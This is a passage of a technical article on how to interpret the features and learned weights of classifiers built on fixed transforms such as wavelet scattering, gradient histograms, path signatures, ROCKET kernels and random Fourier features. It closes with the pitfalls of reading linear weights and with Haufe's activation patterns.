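Sharp attacks and noise also excite many values of λ₂ at once. Noise does this because the envelope of a narrow band of noise fluctuates even when its loudness is constant. Andén and Mallat estimate that these fluctuations add at most on the order of √(4/π − 1) · √(λ₂Q₁/(λ₁Q₂)) to the ratio, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of wavelets per octave in the two filter banks. For λ₁ = 1,000 Hz, λ₂ = 8 Hz, Q₁ = 8 and Q₂ = 1, this is about 0.13. Steady noise could therefore produce roughly the same ratio as a tone with quarter-depth tremolo.

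The averaging removes the position of an event within its window. In the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel classifier, each output position covers about 18 samples, and the averaging windows overlap, so an index such as "third position" gives only a rough location. The averaging can also remove the direction of time. With a Morlet wavelet, playing a sound backwards reverses its envelopes. If one symmetric window covers the whole sound, a struck note that dies away therefore has the same coefficients as its reversal, which swells and then stops abruptly.

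A path also contains no information about how the timing of one band relates to that of another. Andén, Lostanlen and Mallat show that the transform cannot detect time shifts that differ from band to band, because it is a tree in which no filter combines two bands. If the high notes of a recording start slightly later than the low notes, each band's envelope is shifted but otherwise nearly unchanged, and averaging hides the shift. Their joint time-frequency scattering replaces the second wavelet with a two-dimensional one that covers both time and frequency. It can measure how fast a gliding tone rises, but the computation is no longer a tree.

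### Morlet wavelets and Mexican hats

Describing λ₂ as a modulation frequency assumes that the modulus produces a smooth envelope. This requires a complex wavelet that responds almost only to positive frequencies, such as the Morlet wavelet. The real and imaginary parts of its response to a tone are a quarter of a cycle apart, so one peaks where the other crosses zero, and the modulus has no ripple at the tone's frequency.

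The envelope of a band cannot fluctuate at frequencies much higher than the band's width, because its fastest fluctuations come from beating between frequencies at opposite edges of the band. With λ₁ = 1,000 Hz and eight wavelets per octave, that limits λ₂ to about 125 Hz. *Audio Texture Synthesis with Scattering Moments* (2013) therefore computes only paths with λ₂ below λ₁, and most software for complex wavelets does something similar. Mallat proved, for a restricted class of wavelets, that energy moves towards lower frequencies as paths get longer. In Bruna and Mallat's measurements on images with Morlet wavelets, paths of decreasing frequency held over 99% of the energy.

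With a real wavelet, a steady tone comes out of the filter as a cosine, and the modulus folds its negative half upwards. The result still pulses, twice per cycle:

|cos ωt| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos 2ωt − …

The ripple at 2ω is two thirds as large as the average, so the second wavelet responds to a steady tone as it would to one with a tremolo of depth 2/3 at twice the tone's frequency.

Weber's measurements fit this. One test signal is a sine wave of about 9 Hz with two sudden jumps. With Morlet wavelets, its large second-order coefficients lie on paths where λ₂ is below λ₁. With Mexican-hat wavelets, the largest ones are around λ₁ = 9.48 Hz and λ₂ = 21.8 Hz, where λ₂ is more than double λ₁. (Weber writes the second filter first, so this path appears in the thesis as (21.8, 9.48).) The effect is weaker on another test signal, a row of sharp bumps, but the coefficients around λ₁ = 23.4 Hz and λ₂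 = 47.0 Hz, about double, are still of the same order of magnitude as those around λ₁ = 23.4 Hz and λ₂ = 3.11 Hz.

Dropping the paths with λ₂ above λ₁ is therefore safe with Morlet wavelets but can discard the largest coefficients with Mexican hats. Saito and Weber keep all 154 paths. A path in their classifier doesn't reliably show how fast a band's strength varies, because the variation may just be the signal's own oscillation.

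### What real wavelets measure instead

Weber offers another way to read these paths, in terms of derivatives. Many real wavelets, including the Mexican hat, are derivatives of some smooth bump θ. The simplest case is the one where both wavelets are first derivatives, ψ₁ = θ₁′ and ψ₂ = θ₂′. (Constant factors that depend on the scales of the filters, and the subsampling between them, do not affect the argument.)

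In a convolution, it makes no difference which of the two functions one differentiates. Filtering with ψ₁ is therefore the same as smoothing the signal with θ₁ and then taking the slope:

g = x ∗ ψ₁ = (x ∗ θ₁)′

The modulus gives |g|, the steepness of the smoothed signal regardless of direction. The second filter does the same thing to |g|:

|g| ∗ ψ₂ = (|g|)′ ∗ θ₂

Where g is positive, |g| equals g and its derivative is g′. Where g is negative, |g| equals −g and its derivative is −g′. Both cases fit into one formula, with sgn(g) standing for the sign of g:

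(|g|)′ = sgn(g) · g′

The second-order coefficient is then

S₂ = |(sgn(g) · g′) ∗ θ₂| ∗ φ

Since g is the slope, g′ is its rate of change. The product sgn(g) · g′ is positive wherever the smoothed signal is getting steeper, uphill or downhill, and negative wherever it is levelling off. Smoothing with θ₂ adds up these changes over a short stretch, and the last modulus treats steepening and levelling off alike. So the coefficient measures how much the steepness changes from place to place. The first filter sets how finely to measure the slope, and the second sets the distance over which to compare steepness.

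If the first wavelet is an n-th derivative, g is the n-th derivative of the smoothed signal and g′ is the (n + 1)-th. The coefficient then combines the sign of one derivative with the size of the next. This is the meaning of Weber's statement that the transform mixes derivatives of different orders.

A second wavelet that is itself a second derivative, such as the Mexican hat, adds another term. The curve |g| has a V-shaped kink wherever g crosses zero. At a crossing tᵢ, its slope jumps from −|g′(tᵢ)| to +|g′(tᵢ)|, and the derivative of a jump is a spike:

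(|g|)″ = sgn(g) · g″ + 2 Σᵢ |g′(tᵢ)| δ(t − tᵢ)

Here δ is a spike with an area of one, which θ₂ then blurs into a bump. (The formula in the main text of Weber's thesis lacks the factor 2, but the derivation in its appendix includes it.)

In the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel classifier both wavelets are Mexican hats, so g is the second derivative of the smoothed signal, and the formula contains the smoothed signal's fourth derivative plus a spike wherever the second derivative crosses zero. The second derivative of a smoothed jump crosses zero in the middle of the jump, and larger jumps give larger spikes there. A cylinder has two jumps, while a bell and a funnel have one each, at opposite ends. The derivative formula therefore connects the path to something that distinguishes the classes, which the frequencies λ₁ and λ₂ alone do not. The formula is harder to apply to noisy signals, because at fine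 scales the noise makes the second derivative cross zero constantly, adding a spike each time. Second wavelets built from higher derivatives add more terms at the crossings, and Weber's general formula is too complicated to read at a glance.

### Scales and orientations in images

Image studies usually use complex wavelets, so the paths can again be understood in terms of envelopes. Each filter has an orientation l and a scale j, with larger j for coarser patterns. A first-order coefficient measures the average strength of patterns at one scale and orientation. Bruna and Mallat compare these coefficients to SIFT, a widely used image descriptor that sums the strength of brightness changes by direction.

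A second-order path has two scales and two orientations, (j₁, l₁, j₂, l₂). According to *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011), its coefficient measures how patterns occur together at two scales and in two directions. For example, if the first filter responds to thin vertical strokes and the second to broad horizontal bands, the coefficient would be large for a page of print, where thin vertical strokes form horizontal rows.

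*FLAMINGO* (2025), which applies the transform to maps of weak gravitational lensing, counts 1 + JL + J²L² coefficients for J scales and L orientations, or 813 for seven scales and four orientations. Of the second-order coefficients, only those with j₂ > j₁ carry useful information, for the same reason that λ₂ has to be below λ₁ in audio. Dropping the other second-order coefficients reduces the total to 365.

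Cheng and Ménard (2021), in *How to quantify fields or textures?*, reduce the number much further for textures, meaning images whose statistics are the same everywhere. If the texture also has no preferred direction, they average over the orientations. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels this leaves 29 numbers: the mean, seven first-order coefficients and 21 second-order ones. They then form two kinds of ratio for each pair of scales:

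s₂₁ = average of S₂/S₁ over all orientations

s₂₂ = average of S₂(l₁ parallel to l₂) / S₂(l₁ perpendicular to l₂)

Cheng and Ménard interpret s₂₁ as a measure of sparsity. It is the image version of the ratio that gave the depth of the tremolo. If the patterns at scale j₁ are concentrated in a few places, their envelope is high there and close to zero elsewhere, which is a very deep modulation. To check this, they placed points at random in images at various densities. All the images have a flat power spectrum, so the spectrum measures only the overall strength of the fluctuations. As the points became sparser, energy moved from the first-order coefficients to the second and higher orders, most strongly at small scales.

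They interpret s₂₂ as a measure of shape. To see its effect, they generated random textures with the same S₁ and s₂₁ but different values of s₂₂, from about 0.5 to 2. Values below 1 gave swirls and bubbles, and values above 1 gave straight lines, wrinkles and filaments. This is good evidence that s₂₂ changes a texture's appearance in this way when the other coefficients are fixed, but weaker evidence that any image with a low s₂₂ contains swirls, since many different images share the same coefficients.

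Cheng and Ménard took about 100,000 satellite images of sea surface temperature and averaged s₂₁ and s₂₂ over all pairs of scales, which reduced each image to two numbers. When they plotted a sample of the images by these numbers, the images fell in a visibly sensible order. They then picked an image with a large eddy and found that its 16 nearest neighbours also showed eddies. Eddies of this kind are rare, and an earlier search for unusual images with a trained neural network had missed them. The comparison slightly favours the scattering coefficients, because Cheng and Ménard started from an eddy, while the earlier search was for anything unusual.

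Astronomers still use reduced coefficients for sparsity and orientation. *Super-resolving Polarized Dust Emission with Transformer-Based Multi-Tracer Fusion* (2026) uses them, alongside other measures of shape, to evaluate a neural network's predicted high-resolution maps of polarized dust emission.

A weight on s₂₁ or s₂₂ is useful for explaining a classifier because its meaning can be put in ordinary words, such as "sparse" or "curvy". However, the ratios describe the image as a whole, so they do not show where the sparse or curvy parts are. Averaging over orientations also removes information about direction, even when the task depends on it.

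Path explanations also miss relations between bands that the transform doesn't capture. Cheng and Ménard point out that a second-order coefficient can only capture interactions between frequencies within the band of the first wavelet. A sharp edge spreads over many bands, so no single path describes it fully. *Rigid-Motion Scattering for Texture Classification* (Sifre and Mallat, 2014) gives an example with two visibly different textures. The vertical parts are in the same place in both, but the horizontal parts of one are shifted relative to the other. Every path starts from a single orientation, so the shift changes none of the averaged coefficients, and s₂₁ and s₂₂ are the same for both textures. Sifre and Mallat solve this by applying the second set of wavelets across orientations as well as positions, which links the vertical parts to the horizontal ones.

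## What an index tells in other fixed feature pipelines

A scattering path is informative because its wavelets have known shapes and each coefficient comes from a single sequence of them. Other fixed transforms index their features differently. In some, the index is nearly equivalent to a location in the image, while in others it is only a list of random numbers.

### Gradient histograms: a place and a direction

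A histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, describes an image by the directions of its edges. At each pixel, the program measures how fast the brightness changes horizontally and vertically, which gives the local edge a strength and a direction. It splits the image into small square cells and makes a histogram for each cell by adding up the edge strengths in each range of directions. It then groups neighbouring cells into overlapping blocks and divides the histograms in each block by their overall norm, so that contrast matters less.

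A common layout for detecting pedestrians uses a window of 64 × 128 pixels, cells of 8 × 8 pixels, nine direction ranges of 20° and blocks of 2 × 2 cells. The blocks move one cell at a time, which gives 7 × 15 positions and 7 × 15 × 4 × 9 = 3,780 features.

The index of each feature consists of a block, a cell and a direction. A positive weight on vertical edges in one cell means that such edges anywhere in its 64 pixels tend to raise the score, and a user can draw this on the image as a short vertical line. The index doesn't give an edge's exact position within the cell, but this helps accuracy. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) tested each stage of the method and found that good results needed fine direction ranges but relatively coarse cells.

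The nine ranges cover only 180°, so an edge from dark to light counts the same as one from light to dark. The normalization makes a weight depend on neighbouring cells. Suppose a cell contains vertical edges with a total strength of 10 and the rest of its block is blank. The feature is then 10/10 = 1. If an edge of strength 24 appears in a neighbouring cell, the norm becomes √(10² + 24²) = 26 and the feature falls to 0.38, although its own cell is unchanged. Most cells belong to four blocks, so the same edges appear in four features with four different weights.

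### Codebooks: a kind of patch without a place

A bag of visual words represents an image by the kinds of small patches it contains. The designer cuts patches from a collection of images, describes each by a short vector such as a SIFT descriptor, and clusters the vectors. The cluster centres, called visual words, form a codebook. This codebook comes from data, so the transform is fixed only in that it does not change while the classifier trains. For a new image, the program assigns each patch to the nearest visual word and computes the share of patches assigned to each word.

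The index is the number of a codebook entry. "Word 37" means nothing by itself, but a user can look up the patches closest to its centre, which might show wheel spokes, for instance. The index doesn't include a position in the image, because the program counts patches from the whole image together.

The sign of a single weight means little here, because a weight is informative only in comparison with the weights on other words. The shares add up to one, so adding 5 to every weight and lowering the intercept by 5 leaves every image's score unchanged.

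For a single image, the position is easy to recover. If image patch p belongs to word k(p) and there are N patches, the score is

α + (1/N) Σₚ w_k(p)

Each patch contributes the weight of its word, divided by N, and the program knows where each patch came from.

Fisher vectors keep more detail by replacing the clusters with a mixture of Gaussian distributions. For each Gaussian and each descriptor dimension, they measure how far nearby patches lie from the mean and how widely those patches spread. With 256 Gaussians and 64 dimensions, this gives 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 features. A weight on one feature refers to a deviation along one descriptor dimension, which is hard to picture, especially if the designer has compressed the descriptors so that each dimension mixes many measurements. Relevance maps can show where the relevant patches are, one image at a time.

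*A Time-Aware Bag-of-Receptive-Fields for Interpretable Irregular Time Series Classification* (2026) does something similar for unevenly sampled time series, using short patterns instead of image patches. It trains a linear classifier and divides each prediction among the patterns using SHAP values, which measure a feature's average effect when it joins different sets of other features. It then colours the observations where each pattern occurs. In the Alembics-Bowls-Flasks dataset of curves, the evidence for one flask lies late in the series, where the curve rises after a deep valley. A missing pattern can also count as evidence, but it has no location to colour, so the method plots a typical example of the most important one beside the series.

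### Path signatures: which channels moved, and in what order

In a path signature, "path" means the curve that the data trace out. A recording with two channels, such as temperature and pressure, gives one point in the plane at each moment, and these points form a curve X from time a to time b. The signature, which Chevyrev and Kormilitzin (2016), in *A Primer on the Signature Method in Machine Learning*, introduce for a general audience, is a list of integrals along this curve. The simplest ones measure the total change in one channel, and the next simplest combine two:

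I(i) = Xⁱ(b) − Xⁱ(a)

I(i, j) = ∫ (Xⁱ(t) − Xⁱ(a)) dXʲ(t), with t running from a to b

Longer integrals continue in the same way. The index is the list of channel numbers, called a word, and its length is the level of the feature. The signed area between two channels, also known as the Lévy area, is

A = ½ (I(1, 2) − I(2, 1))

Suppose channel 1 rises from 0 to 1, and then channel 2 does the same. Channel 1 is already at 1 while channel 2 rises, so I(1, 2) = 1. Channel 2 is still at 0 while channel 1 rises, so I(2, 1) = 0. The signed area is ½. The table compares this with three other recordings.

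| Movement | I(1) | I(2) | I(1, 2) | I(2, 1) | Signed area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rises, then 2 rises | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 2 rises, then 1 rises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −½ |
| Both rise together | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 1 rises, 2 rises, 1 falls, 2 falls | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The total changes are the same in the first three rows, and only the two-channel features distinguish the order.

A weight on I(1, 2) alone does not refer only to order, because the two mixed features always satisfy I(1, 2) + I(2, 1) = I(1) · I(2). Chevyrev and Kormilitzin work out a curve on which the channels change by 5 and 55, and the mixed features are 475/3 and 350/3. These add up to 275, which is 5 × 55. If a classifier gives the two mixed features weights u and v, their contribution is

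u·I(1, 2) + v·I(2, 1) = ½(u + v) · I(1) · I(2) + (u − v) · A

A user has to look at both weights together, because their difference measures how much order matters and their sum measures how much it matters that both channels changed.

*Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) says that a positive area indicates that channel 2 typically follows channel 1. This holds if the channels move in the same direction. In the last row of the table, if channel 2 falls and then rises instead, the area becomes −1 even though channel 1 still moves first. *Say, Echo, Do* (2026) proves a general version for a channel that repeats another after a delay ℓ, scaled by γ and with unrelated variation added. In the long run, the area has the sign of γℓ if the leading channel's correlation with its own past falls steadily as the time gap grows. Without this steady fall, the sign is less reliable. *Follow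 the Leader* (2025), which looks for assets whose prices lead others, relies on a result for discrete series in which the sign matches the direction of the lag only if the lag is one step.

Signed areas are useful when the order of many channels matters. *Dissociating tinnitus patients from healthy controls using resting-state cyclicity analysis and clustering* computes a 33 × 33 matrix of lead-and-lag relations from brain recordings, with 528 distinct pairs. A weight on one of these features identifies two channels and their order, but not when in the recording that order occurred.

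The signature does not depend on how fast the data move along the curve. With only one channel, every feature depends only on the total change, so a noiseless cylinder, which starts and ends at zero, would have the same signature as a signal that stays at zero. Adding time as another channel solves this. If time is channel 1 and a signal starting at zero is channel 2, then I(2, 1) is the area under the signal, I(2, 2, 1) is half the area under its square, and I(2, 1, 1) is the area with each moment weighted by the time left. A bell and a funnel with the same height and endpoints have the same first two values, but the funnel has a larger I(2, 1, 1) because it is highest at the start.

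Features with longer words soon become hard to describe in plain language. *Adaptively Truncated Signature-based Logistic Regression for Semi-parametric Functional Classification* (2025) counts 121 features for three channels up to level four, 81 of which have four-letter words. It describes the higher terms only as intricate interactions and directional geometry. A classifier may still need these terms. *How Fast Do Signatures Learn?* (2026) notes that a linear function of the signature can approximate any continuous function of the curve, but the approximation may take many terms.

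Signature terms are correlated, so it is risky to infer their importance from a sparse model. *On Consistency of Signature Using Lasso* (2023) studies when the lasso gives the coefficients of signature terms the correct signs as the number of examples grows. The conditions it examines require, roughly, that the relevant terms do not predict the irrelevant ones too well. Otherwise the lasso can keep the wrong term even with unlimited data.

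*Signature-based identification of volatility models from path geometry* (2026) shows that a feature's apparent importance can depend heavily on how it is measured. The study trains XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, on signatures up to level four to identify which financial model generated a volatility curve. XGBoost's own importance scores favour higher-level terms, but these terms vary more, which gives the trees more places to split and can inflate the scores. The study also shuffled each feature's values and measured the effect on the predictions. By this measure, the curve's net change was among the top features in both experiments. Shuffling can also mislead, because correlated features can stand in for each other.

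### ROCKET: a small filter and a summary of its output

ROCKET, short for random convolutional kernel transform, classifies time series with thousands of random filters. In the default version, which Dempster, Petitjean and Webb (2019), in *ROCKET*, introduced, each of 10,000 filters, or kernels, has 7, 9 or 11 random weights that sum to zero. A random dilation d spreads them out, so that the kernel multiplies every d-th sample, and a random bias shifts the result up or down:

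zᵢ = bias + Σⱼ ωⱼ x_(i + jd)

The program keeps only each output's maximum and its proportion of positive values. This gives 20,000 features for a linear classifier.

With no dilation or bias, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) turns the series (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0) into (−3, 6, −3, −3, 6, −3). The maximum of this output is 6, and the proportion of positive values is 2/6. Removing the second spike halves the proportion but leaves the maximum at 6. Making both spikes ten times taller raises the maximum to 60 but leaves the proportion unchanged. A weight on the proportion therefore relates to how often the pattern occurs, and a weight on the maximum to how strong its best match is, but neither shows when the pattern occurs.

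The index of a feature identifies its kernel, the kernel's dilation and bias, and the statistic. A plot of the kernel shows only a handful of random numbers. Dempster and colleagues say that a single kernel may capture a relevant feature only very approximately, and that the linear classifier combines a little information from each of many kernels. When they repeated the procedure with new random kernels, accuracy on a typical dataset varied by only about 0.4 percentage points. The weight on a particular kernel can't be essential if another run does about as well without that kernel. *Detach-ROCKET* (2023) removes features step by step, on the grounds that many are irrelevant, but the shorter list that remains still consists of random patterns.

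*MINIROCKET* (Dempster, Schmidt and Webb, 2020) replaces the random kernels with 84 fixed kernels of length nine and keeps only the proportion of positive values, with almost no loss of accuracy. Each kernel has three high values and six low ones, so its shape has a readable name such as HLHLLLHLL. *Inside X-ROCKET* (Brunner) labels every feature with this pattern name and its dilation, input channel and threshold.

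In *X-ROCKET to the moon*, Brunner applies the labels to 2,111 accelerometer recordings from cars on three kinds of road surface. The 84 patterns, 12 dilations, three channels and three thresholds give 9,072 features, and a random forest (another collection of decision trees) classifies 90.19% of the test recordings correctly. The most important single feature is HLHLLLHLL at dilation 2 in the Y channel. It is more useful to add up the importances by channel and by dilation, which shows that the Y channel matters more than the others and small dilations matter more than large ones.

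Brunner equates dilation 2 with 50 Hz because the recordings have 100 samples per second. But 50 Hz is the rate at which the kernel takes samples, not the frequency of a vibration in the road. A kernel that skips every other sample responds equally strongly to vibrations at 10 Hz and 40 Hz. The dilation therefore indicates frequency less specifically than the scale of a wavelet does.

Some successors restore information about time. MultiRocket adds the mean position of the positive values and the length of their longest run, according to the documentation of the software toolkit aeon. *HDC-MiniROCKET* (2022) encodes time explicitly. Lacking this information can seriously hurt accuracy. *Data-Efficient Spectral Classification of Hyperspectral Data Using MiniROCKET and HDC-MiniROCKET* (2025) mentions that it is easy to construct a dataset on which MiniRocket does little better than guessing.

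*ROCKET-LRP* (Ling, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) traces the features behind a single prediction back to individual time steps. It first gives each feature an importance, such as its weight times its value, and sets the smallest 30% of these importances to zero. It assigns the importance of a maximum to the position where the maximum occurs, and divides the importance of a proportion equally among the positive outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method developed for neural networks, then divides each output's importance among the samples in proportion to what they contributed to the sum.

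In the example with two spikes, a weight of 0.9 on the proportion gives an importance of 0.9 × 2/6 = 0.3. Each of the two positive outputs receives half of this, 0.15. At both positions, the kernel's products with the samples are 0, 6 and 0, so the spike there receives the whole 0.15.

Ling and colleagues tested this on artificial data where the samples that determine the class are known. In one task, the class depends on whether a series contains a ten-sample sine wave, and the score is how many of the ten highest-ranked samples belong to the wave. In the other, the class depends on spikes in one of three channels, and the score is how often the top-ranked sample is within one step of a spike. The table gives their results for ROCKET with logistic regression. The last three methods treat the whole classifier as a black box and perturb the raw samples.

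| Method | Wave, 50 samples (of 10) | Wave, 200 samples (of 10) | Spike, 30 samples (%) | Spike, 60 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET-LRP, weight × value | 8.39 | 8.21 | 100.00 | 98.48 |
| ROCKET-LRP, LinearSHAP | 7.53 | 6.84 | 99.22 | 98.48 |
| KernelSHAP | 6.38 | 6.22 | 84.71 | 77.65 |
| Permutation | 6.14 | 6.31 | 90.59 | 80.68 |
| LIME | 1.88 | 0.50 | 8.63 | 10.61 |

Ten samples chosen at random would include, on average, 2 of the wave's samples in the shorter series and 0.5 in the longer one, so LIME does no better than chance on that task. LinearSHAP does worse than the simple product, possibly because it also gives importance to features that are below average. If the evidence is that a pattern is rare, it is misleading to assign that evidence to the few places where the pattern occurs.

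Ling and colleagues also used 12 hours of readings from 35 factory sensors to predict which of four ranges the next hour's defect count would fall in. ROCKET with XGBoost was 68% accurate. When they kept only a quarter of the readings in each example and retrained, accuracy was 52% with the readings ROCKET-LRP ranked highest, 36% with a random quarter and 33% with those KernelSHAP ranked highest. This is weaker evidence than the results on the artificial tasks, because the explanation selects different readings for each example and the pattern of deleted readings may itself reveal the class.

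### Random Fourier features: a direction in the space of inputs

Random Fourier features turn an input x into pairs of numbers, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), where each ω is a random vector with one entry per input sample. Their purpose is to imitate a kernel, which in this setting is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Multiplying the pairs for inputs x and x′ gives

cos(ω·x) cos(ω·x′) + sin(ω·x) sin(ω·x′) = cos(ω·(x − x′))

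Averaged over many random vectors, this approaches a function of x − x′ alone. If the entries of ω come from a normal distribution, that function is the Gaussian kernel, which is close to one for similar inputs and close to zero for distant ones. *Transparent Single-Cell Set Classification with Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2022) uses the approximation to fit a linear model without computing the kernel.

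Although people call ω a frequency vector, it is not a frequency in time. For a Cylinder-Bell-Funnel signal it would be 128 random numbers, one for each sample. If the classifier gives the cosine and sine weights u and v, their contribution is

u cos(ω·x) + v sin(ω·x) = R cos(ω·x − θ)

where R = √(u² + v²) and θ depends on the ratio of the weights. R is the most that the pair can add to the score. The local pattern is −R sin(ω·x − θ) ω, which is always a multiple of ω, so plotting it for any signal gives something that looks like noise. Only the sum over many pairs can produce a recognisable pattern.

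Some methods make random features easier to interpret by constraining the random vectors. *RFFNet* (Otto and Izbicki, 2022) learns a relevance for each input variable. This scales down the irrelevant variables, but the transform is no longer fixed. *ANOVA-boosting for Random Fourier Features* (2024) attributes the variance of the model's output to variables and their combinations. *Transparent Single-Cell Set Classification* instead represents each input, a set of cells, by the average of the cells' random features, and selects a few cells whose average is close to that of the whole set. A user can then examine those cells without interpreting any ω.

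### What makes an index informative

A feature's index is much more informative when the filters are structured. MiniRocket performs about as well as ROCKET, but its structured filters let a user name the patterns and add up importances over comparable groups. An index is also more informative when the feature has local support, meaning that it depends on only a small part of the input. A HOG feature depends on one block of pixels, whereas a random Fourier feature depends on the entire input. ROCKET's features lack local support even when its kernels are short, because it pools each kernel's outputs over the whole series.

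An index is also more informative when few steps mix different measurements. A two-letter signature word describes a relation between two channels that a user can draw, while a four-letter word combines four successive movements. A scattering coefficient has well-structured filters and is local to within its averaging window, but each additional wavelet and modulus makes it harder to interpret.

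## Reading the learned weights path by path

The simplest way to explain a scattering classifier is to list the coefficients with the largest weights and describe their paths. Weber does this for the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel task, with one weight map per class. Each map is a grid with a cell for every pair of filters, and each nonempty cell contains a small plot of the weights at the seven output positions.

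The lasso leaves most cells empty and sets most weights in the other cells to zero. The signals are synthetic, so the frequencies given here are only nominal. The cylinder's most negative weight is on the path (20.7 Hz, 17.4 Hz), towards the front of the signal. The bell has weights at all frequencies, and most of its paths have a single negative weight, also towards the front. Its one strongly positive path is (69.4 Hz, 98.2 Hz), where a negative weight comes just before a positive one. Most of the funnel's weights are towards the rear and many of them are negative, although its largest values are near the front.

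According to the weights, a bell is mostly a signal without a spike at the front, and a funnel is mostly a signal without a spike at the back. This fits the shapes of the two classes, but it comes almost entirely from the output positions and very little from the paths. The bell's positive path has λ₂ above λ₁, so with Mexican-hat wavelets it may respond to the signal's own oscillation rather than to a change in its strength. It also isn't obvious why the cylinder's most negative weight is on a response near the front, since a cylinder jumps up there.

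When the signals are shifted at random, the positions no longer help. The weights are sparser and less consistent in time, and the intercepts are about a tenth as large, with the opposite signs. The cylinder's larger negative weights stay at similar paths and positions in both versions of the task, and Weber suggests this is why the classifier still recognises cylinders well. The maps can't be used to describe bells and funnels. Weber concludes that the weight vectors "aren't terribly informative" on their own, and then synthesizes signals from them.

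Better plots would not solve this problem, because there are three ways in which a correct list of weights can mislead.

### Different weights, same probabilities

A coefficient cannot lower the probabilities of all three classes at once, because they always sum to one. This is true even if all its weights are negative, such as −3 for the cylinder, −1 for the bell and −2 for the funnel.

Only the differences between classes affect a softmax. If v is any vector and we add it to every class's weight vector, the score of each class k becomes αₖ + βₖ·S(x) + v·S(x). The extra term multiplies the numerator of the softmax and every term of its denominator by the same factor, exp(v·S(x)), which cancels. All the rows in this table therefore describe the same classifier:

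| Change to the weights | Cylinder | Bell | Funnel | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −1 | −2 | 6 |
| Add 3 to each | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Add 2 to each | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The lasso removes this ambiguity by selecting the row with the smallest sum of absolute values. With three classes, that is the row whose middle weight is zero, so a fully trained lasso model gives each coefficient at most one positive and one negative weight.

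This affects how to interpret the negative weights in Weber's maps. Suppose a coefficient counts against cylinders but does not help to separate bells from funnels. The weights (−2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2) for cylinder, bell and funnel both express this, and the lasso picks the first because its absolute values sum to 2 rather than 4. A negative weight for the cylinder can therefore be the same evidence as positive weights for the other two classes. A penalty on squared weights would give (−4/3, 2/3, 2/3) instead.

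Weber's description of each class as "neither of the other two" therefore partly results from the penalty. It is still somewhat informative, because a coefficient that counted in favour of cylinders alone would get a single positive weight, and the largest weights do not follow that pattern. To avoid the problem, a user can compare two classes at a time using βₖ − βⱼ, which is the same in every row of the table.

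### Zero weights on informative coefficients

A path can be relevant even if its cell in the weight map is empty. Suppose two coefficients are always equal and the classifier needs a total weight of 3 on them. The weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) give the same scores and the same lasso penalty, so the choice among them is arbitrary. If the second coefficient is always 10% smaller than the first, it needs a weight of 3.33 to give the same scores. The lasso then drops it, even though it contains the same information, unless the program rescales the features first.

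In practice, coefficients are rarely identical, but those from neighbouring scattering paths rise and fall together because their filters overlap. Chance features of the training set can decide which path gets the weight. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, a 2018 discussion of methods for brain imaging, describes the same problem with voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. A voxel that contains information about a stimulus may get zero weight because other voxels suffice.

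Retraining the classifier on several random subsets of the signals shows which coefficients it selects consistently. If the selection varies among neighbouring paths, it is safer to describe the whole group, for example as "slow modulation in the bands around 20 Hz", than to name one path.

### Large weights on uninformative coefficients

A classifier can also give a large weight to a feature that is unrelated to the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurement channels. One channel records a brain signal s plus a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The other records only the disturbance:

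z₁ = s + d

z₂ = d

The best linear classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, because z₁ − z₂ = s. Its weights are (1, −1), so the two channels look equally important, although the second contains none of the signal. A user can conclude from the two nonzero weights only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

A channel that is useless on its own can even get a larger positive weight than the informative one. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have different averages in channel 1 and identical averages in channel 2. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for channel 1 and 0.04 for channel 2. But the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding some of channel 2 cancels part of the noise in channel 1. The best classifier gives channel 1 a weight of 1 and channel 2 a weight of 2, and the weighted sum has a correlation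 of 0.92 with the class label.

Haufe and colleagues state that their argument applies to features from nonlinear processing as well as to sensors, so it covers scattering coefficients. Noise raises these coefficients throughout the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel signals. If one coefficient responds to an edge plus noise and another mostly to noise, a negative weight on the second would improve the estimate of the edge. The cylinder's puzzling negative weight could be such a correction, but the weight map alone is not enough to confirm this.

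Large weights may not often be misleading, because an uninformative feature gets a large weight only if it shares noise with an informative one and that noise is strong enough to be worth cancelling.

### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an activation pattern, which measures how each feature varies with the classifier's output. They call the classifier a backward model because it estimates the signal from the data. The pattern belongs to a forward model, which describes the data as a function of the signal.

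Let z be the vector of features and y = w·z the classifier's output, both measured relative to their averages. Each feature splits into a part that follows the output and a remainder:

z = a y + e

The pattern a is the vector that makes every entry of the remainder e uncorrelated with y. To find it, multiply both sides by y and average over the training inputs. The term with e disappears, which leaves

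Cov(z, y) = a Var(y)

Because y = w·z, the covariance on the left equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The pattern is therefore

a = Σw / Var(y)

In the first example, suppose that s and d are independent, with variances 1 and 4. The variance of z₁ is then 1 + 4 = 5, the variance of z₂ is 4, and their covariance is also 4. With the weights (1, −1), the two entries of Σw are

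5 · 1 + 4 · (−1) = 1

4 · 1 + 4 · (−1) = 0

The output is s, which has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The channel with the signal gets 1 and the channel with only noise gets 0.

The same formula also helps with the lasso. If two identical features each have variance 1 and the lasso gives them weights (3, 0), both entries of Σw are 3 and the variance of the output is 9.

| Features | Weights | Activation pattern |
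|---|---|---|
| Signal plus noise; noise alone | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Different class averages; same class averages | (1, 2) | proportional to (1, 0) |
| Two identical features | (3, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) |

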